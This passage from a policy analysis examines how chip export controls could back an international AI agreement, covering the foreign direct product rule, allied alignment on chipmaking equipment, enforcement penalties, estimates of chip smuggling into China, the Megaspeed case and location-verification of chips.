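The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) gives no security reason for the delay. Beijing has been more open about the connection to trade talks. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) quotes the commerce ministry as saying that its pause carries out what the two sides agreed in those talks. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) describes the rare-earth extension as part of a wider pause while the two sides negotiate a lasting deal. *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (王, 2026) reports that China later also extended its suspension of the near-ban on gallium and other materials.

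The affiliates rule would have closed a gap in America's controls, so suspending it is hard to explain on security grounds alone. Washington seems to have accepted weaker controls in return for materials its manufacturers needed. As with the H20, the deal included no obligations on frontier AI.

When two countries ban exports to each other, they collect no revenue to offset their losses. In a tariff war, each country's tariff revenue offsets most of what it loses from the other's tariff.

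A missing part can also cost a buyer far more than its price. Suppose a carmaker earns $4,000 on each car and can't finish one without $100 worth of magnets. Refusing to sell it magnets for 10,000 cars costs the seller at most $1 million in sales, but costs the carmaker $40 million. The same is true of chips and rare earths, so the United States and China can each do a lot of damage while losing little in sales. That makes their threats believable, but each also has a strong incentive to settle.

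Most other likely outsiders lack China's leverage over the chip industry, so members could deny them chips with less fear of retaliation. Members could also protect themselves from Chinese retaliation by stockpiling rare earths or refining more of their own. Pax Silica aims to secure these supplies, though new mines and refineries will take years to build.

### Making the threat last

A law would be harder to reverse than a licensing policy. On 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach three chip bills to the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales to China of Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months (Faisal 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). It would also give Congress 30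 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The other two bills cover chip tracking and restrictions on chipmaking equipment.

Lobbying can still weaken or stop such a law. Senator Jim Banks, the AI Overwatch Act's main Republican supporter, said Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting the Gain AI Act in 2025. The White House sided with Nvidia, and Congress dropped the measure from the defence bill. The sum is about 0.2 percent of what Nvidia earned from licensed sales to China in one quarter, so lobbying would be worthwhile even with a small chance of success. Nvidia had less influence a year later. PBS News' *Huang knew chips went to China and 'wants to sell more'* (2026) reports that Banks accused Huang of dismissing national-security warnings when senators questioned him on the day Scott gave his approval.

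The proposed ban would make the threat of denial more credible, but it would apply whether or not China accepted safety rules. Beijing had already condemned the plan to put the three bills in the defence package as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). A law written for an AI agreement would also need to commit the government to restoring supply once an outside state complied.

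An agreement could automatically suspend chip licences when inspectors reported a breach and restore them when inspectors found the state in compliance. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a similar procedure for reimposing sanctions. Any participating state could report a serious breach, and United Nations sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the next month. They were legally binding again, but Russia and China refused to recognise them, so cooperation was incomplete. A chip agreement would likewise depend on supplier governments to carry out its decisions.

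Compensating exporters would reduce their reason to lobby. When President Carter stopped most grain sales to the Soviet Union in 1980, the US government took over exporters' contracts to limit their losses. Farmers still resented the embargo, and President Reagan lifted it in 1981, as he had promised them. Paying Nvidia might be even less popular, since the company made $65 billion of profit in one quarter. Compensation may matter more to equipment makers. ASML expects about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue to come from China, so it has relatively more to lose than Nvidia. A Dutch government would have to weigh that loss.

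Members could also tax chips sold to outsiders and exempt one another. This would be the closest equivalent to Nordhaus's tariff, and members' treasuries would lose revenue if they ended it too soon. The 25 percent charge on H200s could have raised about $600 million from the $2.4 billion of licensed sales, if it applied to their full value. But a tax still lets outsiders buy chips for the training runs the agreement restricts, and it is a much smaller penalty than a ban. A country that bought 100,000 chips at $40,000 each would pay an extra $1 billion at that rate, compared with the $40 billion a year that limited access to AI could eventually cost India. A higher tax would be a larger penalty, but above some rate it would raise less money because too many buyers would go without the chips or find another supplier.

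## Keeping allied suppliers in line with the foreign direct product rule

A government can stop its own firms from selling to an outsider, but that achieves little if firms in an allied country fill the orders. The United States tries to prevent this with its foreign direct product rule, which can cover foreign goods even if they contain no American parts.

### Why one supplier can undo a denial

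Suppose the ten members of a climate club each put a tariff on an outsider's goods, and each tariff costs the outsider $1 billion a year. If one member drops out, the yearly penalty falls from $10 billion to $9 billion.

Suppose a state outside the agreement needs 100 etching machines, which carve patterns into silicon, each year and would lose $10 billion without them. Firms in three countries make machines that are about equally good. If two countries ban sales but the third country's firm supplies all 100 machines at an extra $2 million each, the outsider loses only $200 million.

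| | Penalty if every country takes part ($bn) | Penalty if one drops out ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| Tariff | 10 | 9 |
| Denial | 10 | 0.2 |

The country that drops out also picks up the sales that the other two gave up, which makes selling more profitable. But its factories limit how much it can supply. If the outsider is short 100 machines a year and the country's firm can build only 40 more, the outsider still goes without 60.

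Allies need to coordinate export controls where their firms compete. In etching, for example, Applied Materials and Lam Research of the United States compete with Tokyo Electron of Japan, and in memory, Micron of the United States competes with Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea. The Dutch government can keep ASML's EUV lithography machines out of China whatever Japan does, because no other company makes them.

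### What makes a foreign product subject to American law

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies two tests, which it sets out in *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*.

An item meets the product test if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant with essential equipment that is itself a direct product of such technology. The equipment can be foreign, such as a machine that a German company builds from American technology. BIS interprets "essential" broadly, to include listed equipment used at any stage of production, even testing.

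The destination test concerns where the item is going or who is involved in the deal. It usually applies only if the seller knows these facts or has reason to know them.

An item that passes both tests is subject to American export law even if it never enters the United States. BIS decides separately whether the seller needs a licence. It has written several versions of the rule, and four matter most for AI.

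| Version | Foreign-made items covered | Destination or buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei and its listed affiliates (2020) | Any item made with certain American technology or tools | Any deal involving a listed firm |
| Advanced computing (2022) | AI chips and computers that contain them; later also high-bandwidth memory | At first mainly China and other restricted destinations; since 2025 anywhere |
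| Chipmaking equipment (2024) | The most tightly controlled machines | China and other states under a US arms embargo |
| Listed chipmakers (2024) | A wider range of machines and parts | Any deal involving a listed chipmaker |

The two 2024 versions also cover machines that merely contain a chip made with American tools. In *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), BIS says these tools are so common in chip factories that exporters can presume one was used to make any given chip. Modern chipmaking machines all contain chips, so nearly all of them would meet the product test.

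Under an older test, foreign-made goods bound for China normally come under American law if controlled American content makes up more than 25 percent of their value. A $10 million foreign machine with $2 million of controlled American parts is below that threshold, at 20 percent. The foreign direct product rule could still cover the machine because it contains a $5 chip from a factory that uses American tools. For some chipmaking equipment, BIS has also reduced the content threshold to zero if the machine contains an American chip.

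### A German chip made in Taiwan

Suppose a German company designs a powerful AI chip and has TSMC make it in Taiwan, with no American firm involved in the design or sale.

1. TSMC's factories use American machines, and the chip is powerful enough to be on the list of controlled items, so it passes the product test.
2. The advanced-computing version covers such chips wherever they are going, so it passes the destination test too.
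3. The buyer then determines whether the sale needs a licence. An ordinary German buyer wouldn't need one, but a Brazilian buyer would. If the chip were going to China, officials would presume refusal.

BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) made the second step easier to satisfy by extending the advanced-computing version worldwide. The rule of November 2026 kept that scope, so Washington can add a licence requirement for another country, as it did for Brazil, without first claiming authority over chips from Taiwan.

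Whether a foundry needs a licence also depends on who designed the chip. In October 2023 BIS blacklisted two Chinese chip designers and their subsidiaries. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2023), a trade law firm, say foundries then needed a licence to send these companies the chips they had ordered. But a foundry may not know who a chip is really for. In 2024 it emerged that chips TSMC had made for Sophgo, another Chinese company, matched one inside a Huawei AI processor. BIS now has foundries presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is a restricted AI chip, and the November 2026 rule left them fewer ways to show otherwise, according to Morrison Foerster.

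TSMC has good reason to comply because it depends on American machines, spare parts and maintenance. BIS can fine a foreign company that breaks the rule and, in serious cases, cut it off from American goods.

### From Huawei's chips to the machines that make them

BIS put Huawei on its blacklist in May 2019, but this hardly affected chips from Taiwan, which contained little American content. In May 2020 BIS applied the foreign direct product rule to chips Huawei designed. Huawei could still buy other companies' chips, so in August BIS extended the rule to any item made with certain American technology or tools. TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix all stopped supplying Huawei that September. Huawei's revenue fell 29 percent in 2021, partly because it had also sold its budget phone brand.

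The rule kept the best foundries from serving Huawei, so Huawei turned to SMIC, which by 2023 was using foreign machines to make advanced phone chips for it. China could still build up its own foundries if it could buy the equipment.

In October 2022 the United States restricted what American toolmakers could sell and service in China, while their Dutch and Japanese competitors could still do both. The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, said the Netherlands wouldn't copy the American measures one for one. After negotiations with Washington, both allies introduced their own controls in 2023. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July, and said the rules weren't aimed at any particular country. The Netherlands began requiring licences for ASML's more advanced deep-ultraviolet lithography machines in September. It was already keeping the company's extreme-ultraviolet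 machines out of China.

These controls still let suppliers sell a lot of equipment to China. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14 percent in 2022 to 49 percent in the second quarter of 2024. Tokyo Electron also got nearly half its revenue from China that quarter. Chinese companies were probably stockpiling machines in case of tighter controls, so these figures overstate what the two firms would lose in a normal year.

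ASML has opposed further restrictions. Peter Wennink, its chief executive until 2024, warned that China would develop its own machines if it couldn't buy them. His successor, Christophe Fouquet, said it was becoming harder to argue that the restrictions were about national security rather than economics. Both have a commercial interest, but Wennink's warning would also apply to an AI agreement that withheld machines.

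In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that Washington was threatening to use the foreign direct product rule if ASML and Tokyo Electron kept giving China access to advanced technology. Dick Schoof, then the Dutch prime minister, said his government would take ASML's economic interests into account. Chinese officials had reportedly threatened to retaliate if Japan tightened its controls, and Toyota feared losing access to the minerals it needed for cars.

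### The exemptions of December 2024

BIS applied the rule to chipmaking equipment that December, but exempted exports from 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands. It said it exempted them because their governments belonged to multilateral export-control groups and had the legal power to control the equipment. It didn't claim that their controls already matched its own.

A second, stricter exemption was open to any other country that introduced equivalent controls, which meant listing the same equipment and applying the same licensing policy. South Korea and Taiwan were not among the 33, so they would have to qualify this way. Neither exemption covered companies with headquarters or parent companies in China.

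The same package also restricted South Korea's memory makers. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) lists high-bandwidth memory among the controlled items. Samsung and SK Hynix needed American licences to sell it to China, even from Korean factories, and officials would normally refuse them. Samsung had more to lose, because SK Hynix sold most of its supply to Nvidia. The present shortage has made lost Chinese sales easier to replace.

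The two companies also have large memory factories in China, which need American equipment. Washington had let them import most of it without individual licences, but in August 2025 it announced an end to this arrangement, as BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) records. It would license equipment to keep existing factories running but not to expand or upgrade them. South Korea's trade ministry stressed that the factories' stable operation mattered to global supply, and SK Hynix said it would work with both governments to limit the damage. At the end of 2025, Washington gave the two companies annual approvals for 2026. A supplier that must ask permission every year is in a weak position to resist American demands on other matters.

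### Servicing and the 150-day deadline

Chipmaking machines need regular maintenance and spare parts, so a supplier can also put pressure on an outsider by refusing to service machines it has already sold. The US bars American firms from servicing equipment in Chinese factories known to make advanced chips. ASML and Tokyo Electron can still service their machines there, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* Since at least 2024, Washington has pressed the Dutch and Japanese governments to stop this.

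In April 2026 members of Congress from both parties introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act. Officials would have 60 days to identify the equipment and factories the bill covers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*. The Commerce Department would then have 150 days to negotiate matching controls, mainly with the Netherlands and Japan. If the talks failed, the department would have to extend the foreign direct product rule to any foreign chipmaking tool with American software, technology or components.

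The Office of Senator Ricketts (2026), a sponsor, says the bill would cut off foreign equipment and servicing to every facility run by Huawei, SMIC and three other Chinese chipmakers. The Office of Senator Kim, another sponsor, emphasises that diplomacy would come first and that the government could take more time by issuing a national-security waiver.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April, but it hadn't become law by 22 July (TrendForce, *USMCA Enters Annual Review*, 2026). One of the three chip bills due to be attached to the annual defence bill restricts chipmaking equipment, so Congress may soon impose tighter terms.

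### Bosch and Applied Materials

BIS announced two large penalties in 2026 for sales to blacklisted Chinese companies, but only the Bosch case is based on the foreign direct product rule.

Between September 2020 and September 2024, two German subsidiaries of Bosch sold Huawei about $72 million of sensors and automotive software without licences. The sensors detect things like motion and pressure in phones, watches and cars. According to BIS's *Order Relating to Robert Bosch GmbH* (2026), the main component of nine of the eleven sensor models came from a Bosch plant in Germany. Bosch made it with another non-American company's machines, which were direct products of American technology or software. Those nine models therefore needed an American licence to be sold to Huawei.

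Foreign companies that want to avoid penalties spread the rule through their own contracts, which helps BIS apply it in places where it has few staff. But Bosch's staff had confused the rule with the 25 percent content test. In August 2020, eight days after BIS widened the rule, a compliance employee told managers that sensors with less than 25 percent American content needed no licence. A packaging contractor and the machine supplier both sent warnings, but the sales continued for four years.

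Bosch reported the violations itself and agreed to a penalty of $36 million, half the value of the sales. The company's annual revenue is about $90 billion. The Justice Department's *National Security Division Announces First Declination* shows that Bosch avoided criminal prosecution.

After Washington restricted sales to SMIC, Applied Materials partly built ion implanters (machines that fire charged atoms into silicon) in Massachusetts, then finished and tested them in South Korea. It shipped them from there to SMIC without licences, believing that the work in Korea made them foreign products with too little controlled American content to need any. BIS decided that they were still American because the Korean plant had added few or no parts from outside the United States. Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million, which was twice the value of the goods and the legal maximum.

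That case rests on the machines' American origin. Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026) notes that BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to such equipment for SMIC only after these shipments. BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026) says the company sped up its move to Korea partly because it feared losing orders to foreign competitors while it waited for licences. So uneven controls among allies can also make American firms less willing to comply.

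### Redesign, blocking laws and resentment

A company can try to escape American law by removing American technology from its products. After the United States put satellites under its arms-export rules in 1999, the European manufacturer now called Thales Alenia Space developed satellites without controlled American parts, and China launched several of them.

Escaping the foreign direct product rule is harder than just replacing American parts, because a toolmaker would also have to find chips made without American tools. ASML would also have to replace the light sources it develops in San Diego. But a wider rule gives companies more reason to invest in alternatives, so using the rule often could weaken it over time.

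The United States also depends on ASML. If Washington cut ASML off from American parts, it would interrupt the supply of machines to Intel and to TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips. A fine is therefore a more believable threat than a complete cut-off.

Governments can also forbid their companies to obey foreign restrictions. A 1996 European Union law does this for certain American sanctions on Cuba and Iran, but it doesn't cover the chip controls. When American sanctions on Iran returned in 2018, many large European companies left the country despite the law, because they valued access to the American market more than their business in Iran. China adopted its own blocking rules in 2021. A company with factories in China, such as Samsung, could face penalties in either China or the United States for obeying the other.

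Allied governments may resent the rule even if their companies comply with it. Their countries lose the sales and face any Chinese retaliation, while American officials decide which sales to allow. Western European governments raised similar objections during the Cold War embargo. Capstone's *The US’ Unprecedented Threat to Foreign Semiconductor Firms* calls the MATCH Act a major extension of American authority abroad that would in practice force allies to adopt similar controls.

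### Alignment as a condition of membership

Exemptions may answer part of this objection. Suppose a country's toolmakers earn $2 billion a year from sales to an outsider. Without the American rule, joining the denial would cost the country that income. If the rule would block the sales anyway, the country loses the money whether or not it joins, but adopting its own controls would exempt it from the rule and at least let it decide on licences itself. It then has a reason to align, much as a country might join a climate club to escape the club's tariff.

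In 2022 the United States extended the foreign direct product rule to a wide range of goods bound for Russia, but exempted allies that introduced similar controls. South Korea was not on the first list of exempt countries, so its manufacturers thought they might need American licences. South Korea agreed to matching controls within days, and BIS dates its exemption to 10 March 2022. But Russia was a much smaller market for Korean firms than China, and most of the allies already wanted to punish Russia for invading Ukraine.

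Washington also set a precedent in lithography in October 2023, when it claimed authority over some of ASML's older machines by reducing the American content permitted without a US licence to zero. The rule exempted machines that the exporting country controlled itself. The Netherlands introduced its own licences for these machines in September 2024, which returned the decisions to the Dutch government. ASML called this a technical change and expected no effect on its finances.

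BIS also rewards countries that adopt matching export controls. A licence exception introduced in September 2024 lets American exporters send them certain sensitive technologies without individual licences. BIS's *Updated License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024) added Denmark, Finland and Japan as eligible destinations for some items that month.

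An AI agreement could use the same method with different conditions. Supplier states would be exempt if they joined the agreement and withheld AI inputs from outsiders. The licence requirement for an outsider would end when it joined. The supplier states would need to agree, perhaps through Pax Silica, on who decides whether a state qualifies, because BIS can currently change the list of exempt countries by itself.

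The method also depends on the United States staying in the agreement. Belfield considers five supplier states necessary. The rule gives the United States leverage over the other four, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, but none of them has comparable leverage over the United States. They could threaten to withhold machines, memory or chips, but withholding them would also hurt their own companies. When President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell H200s to China, the United States was still pressing the Netherlands and Japan to restrict their toolmakers. Allies will find it harder to justify giving up sales if American companies can win exceptions for their own.

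## Chip smuggling compared with tariff evasion

Even if every supplier state refuses to sell chips to an outsider, a buyer in a third country can pass chips on to it. Exporters also evade tariffs, but members can enforce a tariff much more easily than a chip ban.

Members collect a penalty tariff at their own borders. Customs officers can hold a shipment until the importer pays, and the government keeps the revenue, so it profits from enforcing the rule. Chip denial has to keep working after the chips have been sold and shipped, when it depends on the buyer, the data centre's operator, and customs officers in countries such as Malaysia, whose governments may gain little from enforcement and lose business by it.

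An exporter who evades a 4 percent tariff on a $1 million shipment saves $40,000 and has to cheat again on the next shipment, whereas a smuggled chip works for years. If smugglers deliver 10,000 chips a year to a state outside the agreement and each lasts five years, that state has 50,000 in use by the fifth year. When members close a tariff loophole, they collect the full duty on the next shipment, but arresting a smuggler does not remove the chips already delivered.

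### Rerouted goods and rules of origin

Exporters can avoid a tariff by sending goods through a country that faces lower duties, a practice economists call trade deflection. Customs officers use rules of origin to decide where a product comes from, which is usually the last country where a manufacturer substantially transformed it. Many trade agreements also require a minimum share of the product's value to be added there, often around 40 percent. A Chinese bicycle that someone reboxes in Vietnam is still Chinese. But if a Vietnamese factory buys $55 of Chinese parts and sells the finished bicycle for $100, it has added 45 percent of the value, and a 40 percent rule would treat the bicycle as Vietnamese.

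The American tariffs on China that began in 2018 show how hard it is to measure deflection. In *Exports in Disguise?* (2024), Ebehi Iyoha, Edmund Malesky and colleagues first looked for products that Vietnam both bought from China and sold to the United States, and found that about 16 percent of Vietnam's exports to the United States in 2021 might have been rerouted Chinese goods. This method can overcount, because one firm may import Chinese chairs for Vietnamese homes while another makes chairs for Americans. When the researchers counted only firms that imported a product from China and exported the same product to the United States, the share fell to about 2 percent.

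Higher duties encourage evasion. Raymond Fisman and Shang-Jin Wei compared Hong Kong's records of its exports to China with China's records of the same imports. In *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion* (2004), they found that each extra percentage point of tax on a product widened the gap between the two records by about 3 percent.

A low penalty tariff should therefore lead to little evasion. Suppose an outsider sells members $100 billion of goods a year and owes $4 billion under a 4 percent tariff. If it avoids the tariff on a tenth of those goods by rerouting them, at a cost of 1 percent of their value, it saves only $300 million. The 50 percent tariff in Bourany's climate club would be much more tempting to evade.

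### How chips reach denied buyers

The Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, describes two routes for smuggling chips into China in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). In the first, shell companies in third countries buy fairly small batches from resellers and send them on. In the second, smugglers set up a real cloud company, order large volumes directly from server makers or chip companies, and forward some of the chips to China. Some sellers told reporters that they labelled shipments as tea or toys.

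Chinese companies can also use chips that stay abroad, by renting them or buying them through foreign subsidiaries. In March 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune (2025) summarised, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data. They planned to train models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home. Subsidiaries of Chinese companies need an American licence to buy such chips, but until November 2026 renting them from a company based elsewhere was generally legal.

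One warning sign is a company that orders more chips than it could plausibly use. A Bangkok firm called OBON reportedly received about $2.5 billion of servers, in a case that led American prosecutors to charge a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro in March 2026. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, points out that running the servers would have taken more than 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, when all of Thailand had only a few hundred.

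### How many chips get through

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so researchers extrapolate from known cases.

| Estimate | Period | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | about 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 chips |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100s' worth | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100s' worth | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

CNAS modelled both smuggling routes, taking the number of front companies and the size of their orders from news reports. It estimated that smuggling supplied between 1 and 40 percent of the computing power for AI training that China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10 percent. For running models, the median was 6 percent.

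Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses two methods to estimate how much computing power has been smuggled into China, measured in H100 equivalents. The first starts with public allegations about chips leaving legal supply chains, which total nearly 300,000. It adjusts this figure up, assuming that only about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, and down for false allegations and chips that never reached China, which gives a median of 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China by their likely sales and gives 700,000. Blending the two gives 660,000, or about a third of the AI computing power in China.

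Two disputed cases, Super Micro and the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, make up nearly 90 percent of the documented allegations, so the evidence is less varied than the total suggests. The model does allow for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's chips reached China. The three estimates also aren't independent, because ChinaTalk built on CNAS's figure for 2024 and Epoch AI adapted part of CNAS's method.

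Comparing importers' and exporters' trade records, as Fisman and Wei did, provides a separate check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to an analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At about $31,000 a chip, the average in the Super Micro case, the gap would equal roughly 100,000 chips. Part of the gap may not come from smuggling, because Malaysian-made servers shipped through another country can appear in one set of records and not the other.

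Tariff evaders hide goods from the importing country. With smuggled chips, the false paperwork is more likely to be in the exporting country, because selling restricted chips is legal in China and the importer has little to hide there.

Researchers have traced only a small part of this trade shipment by shipment. C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million (C4ADS, 2026). It thinks this almost certainly understates the trade, because it counted only chips that documents named explicitly.

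The share also depends on what counts as China's computing. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the total, including chips rented abroad, at the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s, with a range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. Epoch AI's median would be about a quarter of that total. Grunewald, who also worked on the CNAS estimate, thinks smuggled and rented chips together probably provide almost half.

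### What smuggling does to the penalty

Smugglers charge more than the legal price, so counting smuggled chips may overstate how much smuggling weakens the penalty. Epoch AI reports that smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price.

Suppose a state outside the agreement wants 100,000 chips, which would cost $40,000 each if it could buy them legally. A frontier AI project would use 20,000 of them and value each at $140,000. Ordinary businesses would use the other 80,000 and value each at $60,000. Going without the chips costs the project $2 billion and the businesses $1.6 billion, for a total penalty of $3.6 billion.

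| Chips smuggled in | Penalty ($bn) | Share of the project's chips supplied |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | 0% |
| 20,000 at $80,000 | 2.4 | 100% |
| 20,000 at $60,000 | 2.0 | 100% |
| 50,000 at $60,000 | 2.0 | 100% |

When a fifth of the chips get through at double the price, the penalty falls by a third, but the frontier project gets all the chips it wants because it can outbid everyone else. In the last row, the extra 30,000 chips don't reduce the penalty because businesses pay exactly what the chips are worth to them. Smuggling can therefore leave most of the economic pressure in place while defeating the limit on what the outsider can build.

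The figures in the table are for foreign smugglers. If the smugglers live in the outsider state, their markup stays in its economy, which would cut the penalty in the second row by $800 million, to $1.6 billion. Members collect the revenue from a tariff but receive none of the smugglers' markup.

### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed bought Nvidia servers, installed them in Southeast Asia and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Grunewald, drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, says Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. The rentals were generally legal as long as neither Megaspeed nor its ultimate parent was headquartered in China. But Alibaba reportedly lent the company money and took its Malaysian business as collateral, and New York Times reporters who visited its Singapore office in 2025 found two employees.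 C4ADS says Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China.

In late 2025 Nvidia audited Megaspeed's chips at the US government's request. It found about 86,000 but couldn't find the other 50,000. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but it hasn't published a count. It told officials it had visited eight data centre operators, but two of them said they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. In October 2026, Jensen Huang insisted that Nvidia had "counted every one", as ChinaTechNews.com's *Nvidia CEO says ties with Megaspeed were normal* (2026) reports.

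Nvidia says it blocked further sales to Megaspeed in June 2025, a month after Commerce Department investigators asked for its sales records. Bloomberg found that the chips kept arriving, according to *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). Megaspeed reportedly bought from the server maker Aivres as well as from Nvidia, so ending direct sales may not have cut off its supply.

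The case became a scandal because of Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of spying for China. She isn't related to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, but in November 2026 he admitted to an affair with her. After Singapore detained her, Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, contacted the Commerce Department officials investigating Megaspeed. Teter later told House investigators that one "must consider the possibility" that Jensen Huang had wanted this as a favour to her, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026). Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns, board of directors announce*, but was running the company again by the start of December.

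On 1 December two House committees questioned Huang for 11 hours. In a prepared statement quoted in Gioino (2026), *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, he said that to the best of his knowledge Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, said Huang then admitted under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted there, which he had previously denied. That admission was about Nvidia chips in general, not Megaspeed's specifically.

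In *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), the House Foreign Affairs Committee's Republicans said Huang couldn't recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed or why it had stopped. Two days later, he told the Senate Banking Committee that Nvidia had stopped because Megaspeed had resisted inspections (The News International's *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says* (2026)).

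| Claim | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Some Nvidia chips reached China despite the controls | Huang admitted this under oath, according to Meeks |
| Megaspeed sent chips to China | US officials suspect it, Megaspeed denies it, and Huang says he knows of no diversion |
| Nvidia has located all of Megaspeed's chips | Nvidia says it has found substantially all of them, but two data centre operators dispute part of its account |
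| Alice Huang spied for China | US officials suspect it; Jensen Huang doesn't believe he gave her confidential information |
| The government failed to warn Nvidia | Nvidia says it received no formal warning, and Congress is asking for the records |

The Bureau of Industry and Security can send a company a letter saying it needs a licence to supply a particular customer. Nvidia says it never received one about its customer Megaspeed. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, has blamed Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, for not blacklisting Megaspeed sooner. If officials had suspicions but didn't share them with Nvidia, they left it to decide whether to keep supplying a customer from which it was earning billions.

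### Licences for subsidiaries, landlords and neighbours

The United States first put pressure on the countries that chips pass through. In March 2025 Malaysia's trade minister said the United States had asked his government to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips (Fortune, 2025). Malaysian staff would then be enforcing an American rule.

On 31 May 2026 the bureau confirmed that exporters still needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China, even if the chips were going to a subsidiary in another country. The requirement dated from November 2023, but exporters had been unsure whether it still applied after the government stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule. The bureau let genuine data centre operators keep using the chips they had. Chinese companies could still rent from non-Chinese providers, and Megaspeed said it was one.

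The November 2026 licence rule for data centres restricts those rentals. Its threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s, or around 300 of the newer B200s.

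A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take more than four years on 760 H100s running at half their rated speed for 8-bit arithmetic. The rule adds together the chips in data centres that are networked to work as one, to stop companies from splitting up a large cluster. But a Chinese company could rent 700 H100s at each of 100 unconnected sites. Those 70,000 chips would be poorly suited to training a frontier model, but they could run models for a great many users.

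According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also covers a data centre that takes on Chinese customers after receiving its chips. Centres already above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence or risk losing future supplies. This gives Washington some influence over chips already exported, because operators will want to buy the next generation.

The same rule requires licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, which penalises whole countries for what some companies there may have done, even if their governments are helping. Singapore still faces the requirement, although it charged three men in 2025 over servers worth $390 million and is prosecuting the chief executive of Aperia, another cloud company, who has pleaded not guilty.

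Members of an AI agreement would want these countries to join, but none of them can end the requirement by accepting AI safety rules. Smugglers can also move to countries outside the five, such as India, which C4ADS identified as one of the routes.

A club could instead exempt any state that registers its chips and lets inspectors count them. The inspections would need funding. CNAS calculated that smugglers probably made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases, compared with the $55 million a year that the US Bureau of Industry and Security had to enforce export controls.

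### Checking where chips are

CNAS recommends that chip designers add software that would let owners prove their chips aren't in China. Officials could then require regular proof as a condition of importing more. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software for checking a chip's location. One of the three bills due to be attached to the defence bill covers chip tracking.

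One way to check a chip's location is to time a message. A trusted server in Singapore sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres a millisecond. If the round trip takes 4 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than about 400 kilometres away by fibre, which rules out mainland China, roughly 2,000 kilometres away. A slow network can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer, so a quick reply is strong evidence that the chip is nearby, while a slow one may be a false alarm.

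This would have helped with Megaspeed. Inspectors could have checked the 86,000 installed chips without visiting each site, and concentrated on the 50,000 that didn't respond. Those chips wouldn't necessarily have been smuggled, because a chip still in its box can't respond to a message. Nvidia says it found most of the missing chips after visiting more warehouses.

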